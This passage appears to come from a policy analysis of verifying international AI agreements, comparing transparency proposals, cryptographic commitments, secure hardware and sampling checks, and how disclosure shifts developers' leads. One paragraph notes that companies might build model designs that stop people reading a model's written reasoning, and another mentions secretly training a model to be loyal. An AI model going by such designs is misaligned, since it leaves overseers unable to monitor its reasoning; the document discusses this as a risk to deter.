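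Much would therefore depend on whom the inspectors worked for. Coe and Vaynman suggest a third party that reports only whether a state has complied, but both sides would have to trust it. The UN inspections of Iraq in the 1990s show how that trust can fail. The CIA penetrated the inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with people plotting a coup. Saddam Hussein's government obstructed inspections of his palaces and security service. American officials took this as a sign that it was hiding weapons, although it had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996.

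An AI developer that kept inspectors away from its code might be protecting its methods rather than hiding a forbidden training run. If the inspectors could not tell which, the developer would lose the benefits of the agreement because of its caution.

A model's weights reveal its design and, as DePue's analysis indicated, something about the chips on which its training began. But they are valuable to a rival mainly because the rival can use them to run the model.

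The leading developers would lose the most from a rule requiring them to disclose model weights, because they keep their best models closed. If Anthropic had to disclose the weights of its newest model, a trailing developer could make up six or seven months almost immediately, although it would still need chips to serve customers. DeepSeek would lose nothing because it already publishes its weights.

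### Publishing nearly all research

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, whose scenario Gan analysed, set out four options for transparency as part of a plan called AI 2040. The plan assumes that the United States and China agree to limit the pace of AI development and need to verify each other's compliance.

- Total research transparency would make nearly all algorithms, code and documentation public at once. Weights, much of the training data and a few other sensitive items would stay inside the data centres.
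- Filtered transparency would put researchers and computers inside a secured site, with American and Chinese auditors. Reports approved by both sides could leave, and so could the researchers.
- Algorithmic security would also keep the researchers and auditors inside and stop them from communicating with anyone outside.
- A shutdown would ban AI research that needs a lot of compute. Declarations and physical inspections could enforce it without giving anyone access to algorithms.

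The group's best guess is that 67 percent of algorithmic progress would leak under total research transparency, 47 percent under filtered transparency and 14 percent under algorithmic security. It calls these estimates very rough and says its members are not security experts. It does not say how quickly the leaks would happen. It gives no estimate for the shutdown because nobody would be discovering new algorithms.

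These estimates are for leaks in general, but they can also illustrate what rivals would learn from each other. The table assumes that the leader has ten times as many chips and that each side obtains the stated share of the other's efficiency factor, measured on a logarithmic scale. One side's secrets are again worth a factor of four and the other's a factor of two.

| Option | Share that leaks | Leader's advantage if the trailing side has better secrets | Leader's advantage if the leader has better secrets |
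|---|---|---|---|
| No disclosure | 0% | 5 | 20 |
| Algorithmic security | 14% | 5.5 | 18 |
| Filtered transparency | 47% | 6.9 | 14 |
| Total research transparency | 67% | 8.0 | 13 |
| Complete mutual disclosure | 100% | 10 | 10 |

If each doubling is worth a little over three months of lead, total research transparency would set a trailing developer with better secrets back about two months, and algorithmic security would set it back less than half a month. A trailing developer with worse secrets would gain the same amounts. But the leader's secrets may be harder to transfer. If the trailing developer got only 30 percent of the leader's factor of four, and the leader got 67 percent of the trailing developer's factor of two, the leader's advantage would rise slightly, from 20 to 21.

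What would get out depends heavily on the type of information. Under total research transparency, each research data centre could send out only about one megabyte a second, a limit meant to protect the weights. At that speed, ten megabytes of training code would take ten seconds. The weights of DeepSeek's V4-Pro, which would fill at least 0.8 terabytes at four bits per parameter, would take at least nine days. The model's 33 trillion tokens of training text, at about four bytes each, would take about four years.

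The AI Futures Project recommends total research transparency mainly because it expects governments and companies to make better decisions if outsiders can examine the evidence on safety. Under the alternatives, officials would depend on a few auditors or on employees of the companies they were regulating. The group also thinks openness would make it harder for a company or government to abuse its power, for example by secretly training a model to be loyal to it.

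It also argues that disclosure could discourage companies from developing designs that stop people from reading a model's written reasoning. Many researchers consider this ability useful for safety, but a company might gain an advantage by giving it up. If everyone could see and copy such a design at once, the company would have little reason to develop it.

The group expects trailing companies, including those in other countries, to catch up because they would have the leaders' core algorithms and more time to use them. It sees this as a benefit because no one company or country would become too powerful. Anyone could also buy compute in the research data centres to run experiments, which might ease a trailing developer's chip shortage. The group expects the leading AI companies and much of the US executive branch to oppose the plan.

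These expectations are the opposite of what the trailing developer fears, and they depend on the leaders having more to reveal. That is plausible on the evidence so far, but not proven. Even if it is true, public disclosure would still eliminate any secret advantage a trailing company has over its domestic rivals.

### Sharing internal models

A narrower proposal from 2026, internal model transparency, would have companies share models instead of methods. Once a company began using a new model internally, it would have to offer that model to researchers at competing companies. The aim is to weaken the incentive to automate AI research, since a company could no longer keep the resulting research tool to itself.

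In the proposal's example, Anthropic has a strong programming model and Google DeepMind has better data on scientific research. DeepMind could use Anthropic's model to build a better scientific AI, but Anthropic could not use DeepMind's data. The proposal predicts that followers would gain and that China would probably accept an international version for that reason. In the short term, the rule would probably also speed up AI progress overall, because lagging companies could compete again.

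A rival would learn what the model can do but not how its developer trained it, though it could use the model's answers as training data. Unless the rule prohibited such distillation, a trailing developer could cut its compute use several-fold while keeping its own methods secret. It would also gain access to models that American companies now hold back. This is probably the most favourable of the proposals for a trailing developer with good methods of its own.

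Verification would be fairly simple, because inspectors would only have to check that outsiders could use the same model as the company's own researchers. But a company could offer outsiders a weakened version, or charge so much for the real one that nobody used it. The proposal acknowledges both problems but does not solve them.

### Checking rules without learning methods

Verification does not require a person to read the code. Harack and colleagues propose a system in which computers do the reading, and it works roughly as follows:

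1. As a developer trains a model, hardware in its data centre produces cryptographic commitments to the code, data and settings. A commitment is a short string that does not reveal the data but lets the developer prove later that it has not changed them.
2. The developer sends the data in encrypted form to a neutral data centre that both sides have built and inspected together.
3. Computers there check the data against the commitments and test whether the training run followed the rules.
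4. Only the results leave the building.

If the rule is that a run must stay below 10²⁵ FLOP, the result can be a plain yes or no. But twenty such answers can distinguish about a million possibilities, so a state free to ask anything could find out which optimizer a developer used or how it compressed its cache. Both sides would therefore have to agree on the questions or review each other's tests. Harack and colleagues also want states to keep some tests secret so that developers can't prepare for them, which makes review harder. They suggest research on ways to prove that a secret test does only what its author claims, but accept that this may never work perfectly.

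The commitments could come from the AI chips. Some leading chips already support confidential computing, which processes data in a protected area that the machine's operator cannot read. New devices on the network could instead record commitments to all the data passing between chips. Harack and colleagues think states could design, build and install such devices in as little as several months, but say the cost and difficulty of doing this at scale are unknown. They judge that states cannot yet verify compliance with rules on data-centre computations, but could after five years of serious effort, or perhaps sooner.

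*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes six largely independent layers of verification, so that a cheater would have to get past all of them. The layers are security features in the chips, network taps, sensors that measure quantities such as power use, whistleblower programmes, staff interviews, and intelligence gathering. The scheme covers only projects that use thousands of advanced chips for several months, so most small experiments would fall outside it.

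The verification layers differ in how much they could reveal about a developer's methods. A power meter reveals little about an algorithm. A network tap intercepts the data that chips exchange, which could reveal a great deal unless a trusted computer did the analysis. The layers based on people are the closest to being ready, but they depend on employees and intelligence officers who may know or discover the methods. The layers that protect secrets best are the least dependable in the near term. Baker and colleagues expect that determined states could probably get around the chip-based, network and sensor layers until research on them has made substantial progress.

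Several research groups are working on ways to check a training run by repeating parts of it. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) divides the fine-tuning of a proprietary model into blocks, each covering a few layers and a few training steps. The developer commits to the values entering and leaving each block by recording their hashes. Secure hardware then loads a block, checks the hashes and repeats the calculation. The block passes if the new results match the original ones within a set tolerance.

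Checking a random sample of steps can be enough to catch repeated cheating. If the hardware checks 1 percent of the steps, a developer that departs from the declared procedure in n steps escapes detection with probability 0.99ⁿ. The chance of catching it is 63 percent after 100 false steps and 95 percent after 300, but only 1 percent after one.

*Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) uses this kind of sampling to certify that a developer protected the privacy of its training data. The design protects the data but puts the model's architecture, optimizer and update rule in a public specification, so a developer whose advantage lay in its methods would have to reveal them first. A treaty would need a version that also kept the specification inside the secure hardware.

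*Training Witnesses* (2026) proposes a record of training that anyone can check with few resources and without seeing the data. The proposal relies on a trusted verifier that has the model's complete starting state, and on the assumption that the developer cannot tamper with the program that makes the record. A developer that controls its own data centre would have the opportunity and a strong motive to tamper with that program.

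Zero-knowledge proofs could in principle remove the need to trust the hardware. They let a developer prove that a calculation followed a rule without revealing anything else about it. According to *OVIG* (2026), current proof systems require too much computation and are too hard to deploy for routine training of large models. Repeating a training run exactly is also difficult, because highly optimized training systems do not always produce identical results. Accepting results within a tolerance solves that problem but leaves room for small deviations. DeepSeek's specialized code would probably be especially hard to rerun in a facility with different chips.

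*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) surveys a more ambitious idea, a separate processor that guards each AI chip. It would count the chip's operations, record hashes of the training data, and erase its secret keys if someone tried to open it. It could also help prove that a developer had not carried out a forbidden computation, which is harder than proving that a declared one took place. The survey also covers a licensing scheme in which a chip slows down or stops unless a regulator keeps renewing its permission. A country could reasonably refuse that scheme even if it kept every algorithm secret, because whoever controlled the licences would control the country's AI industry.

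Confidential computing and cryptographic commitments already exist, and researchers have designed ways to check samples of a training run, but the jointly trusted data centre and the guard processors are still proposals. Baker and colleagues say that many of the technologies they describe have yet to be built or tested against serious attack. A trailing developer negotiating today could not count on a system that both verified a frontier training run and kept its methods completely secret.

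### One-sided, staged and simultaneous disclosure

The order of disclosure can change who loses from it, because a developer that discloses alone receives nothing in return. For example, the internal model transparency proposal acknowledges that if only American companies had to share their internal models, Chinese companies could keep their own advances while the United States gave up some of its lead.

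Simultaneous disclosure prevents one developer from collecting the other's methods and then withholding its own. It would be easier to arrange if both developers first published commitments to their code and records and then released the contents, because neither could change its submission after seeing the other's. However, a commitment does not prove that the submission is complete. The neutral data centre could test for completeness by training a small model with the disclosed methods and comparing the result with the developer's own, though this might miss a method that helps only at large scale.

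An agreement could also proceed in stages, from compute totals to summaries and then to code. This would limit the damage if one side stopped cooperating, but the process might end after the first stage if the totals showed that one side was twice as efficient. That side would know that full disclosure would set it back about three months relative to the other, and it would have reason to refuse the next stage. The parties could avoid this by committing to all the stages before anyone published a total. They could also compensate the more efficient side for its loss, perhaps with access to chips.

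Delaying disclosure can protect a method without keeping it secret forever. In the earlier example of a method that lasts twelve months and takes the leader five to adopt, immediate disclosure shortened the trailing developer's advantage by seven months. Disclosure after six months would shorten it by only one, and disclosure after seven or more would not shorten it at all. Delay gives weaker protection to methods that stay useful as long as latent attention has.

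Delayed verification creates a different danger, because a developer that breaks the agreement can build up a lead before it is detected, as in the model from *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. An agreement could therefore use different delays for different information. Developers would report compute totals and allow sample checks immediately, so rivals could detect a forbidden training run quickly. They would commit to their code and records at the time of training but open them only a year later, when most of the methods would be worth little to a competitor.
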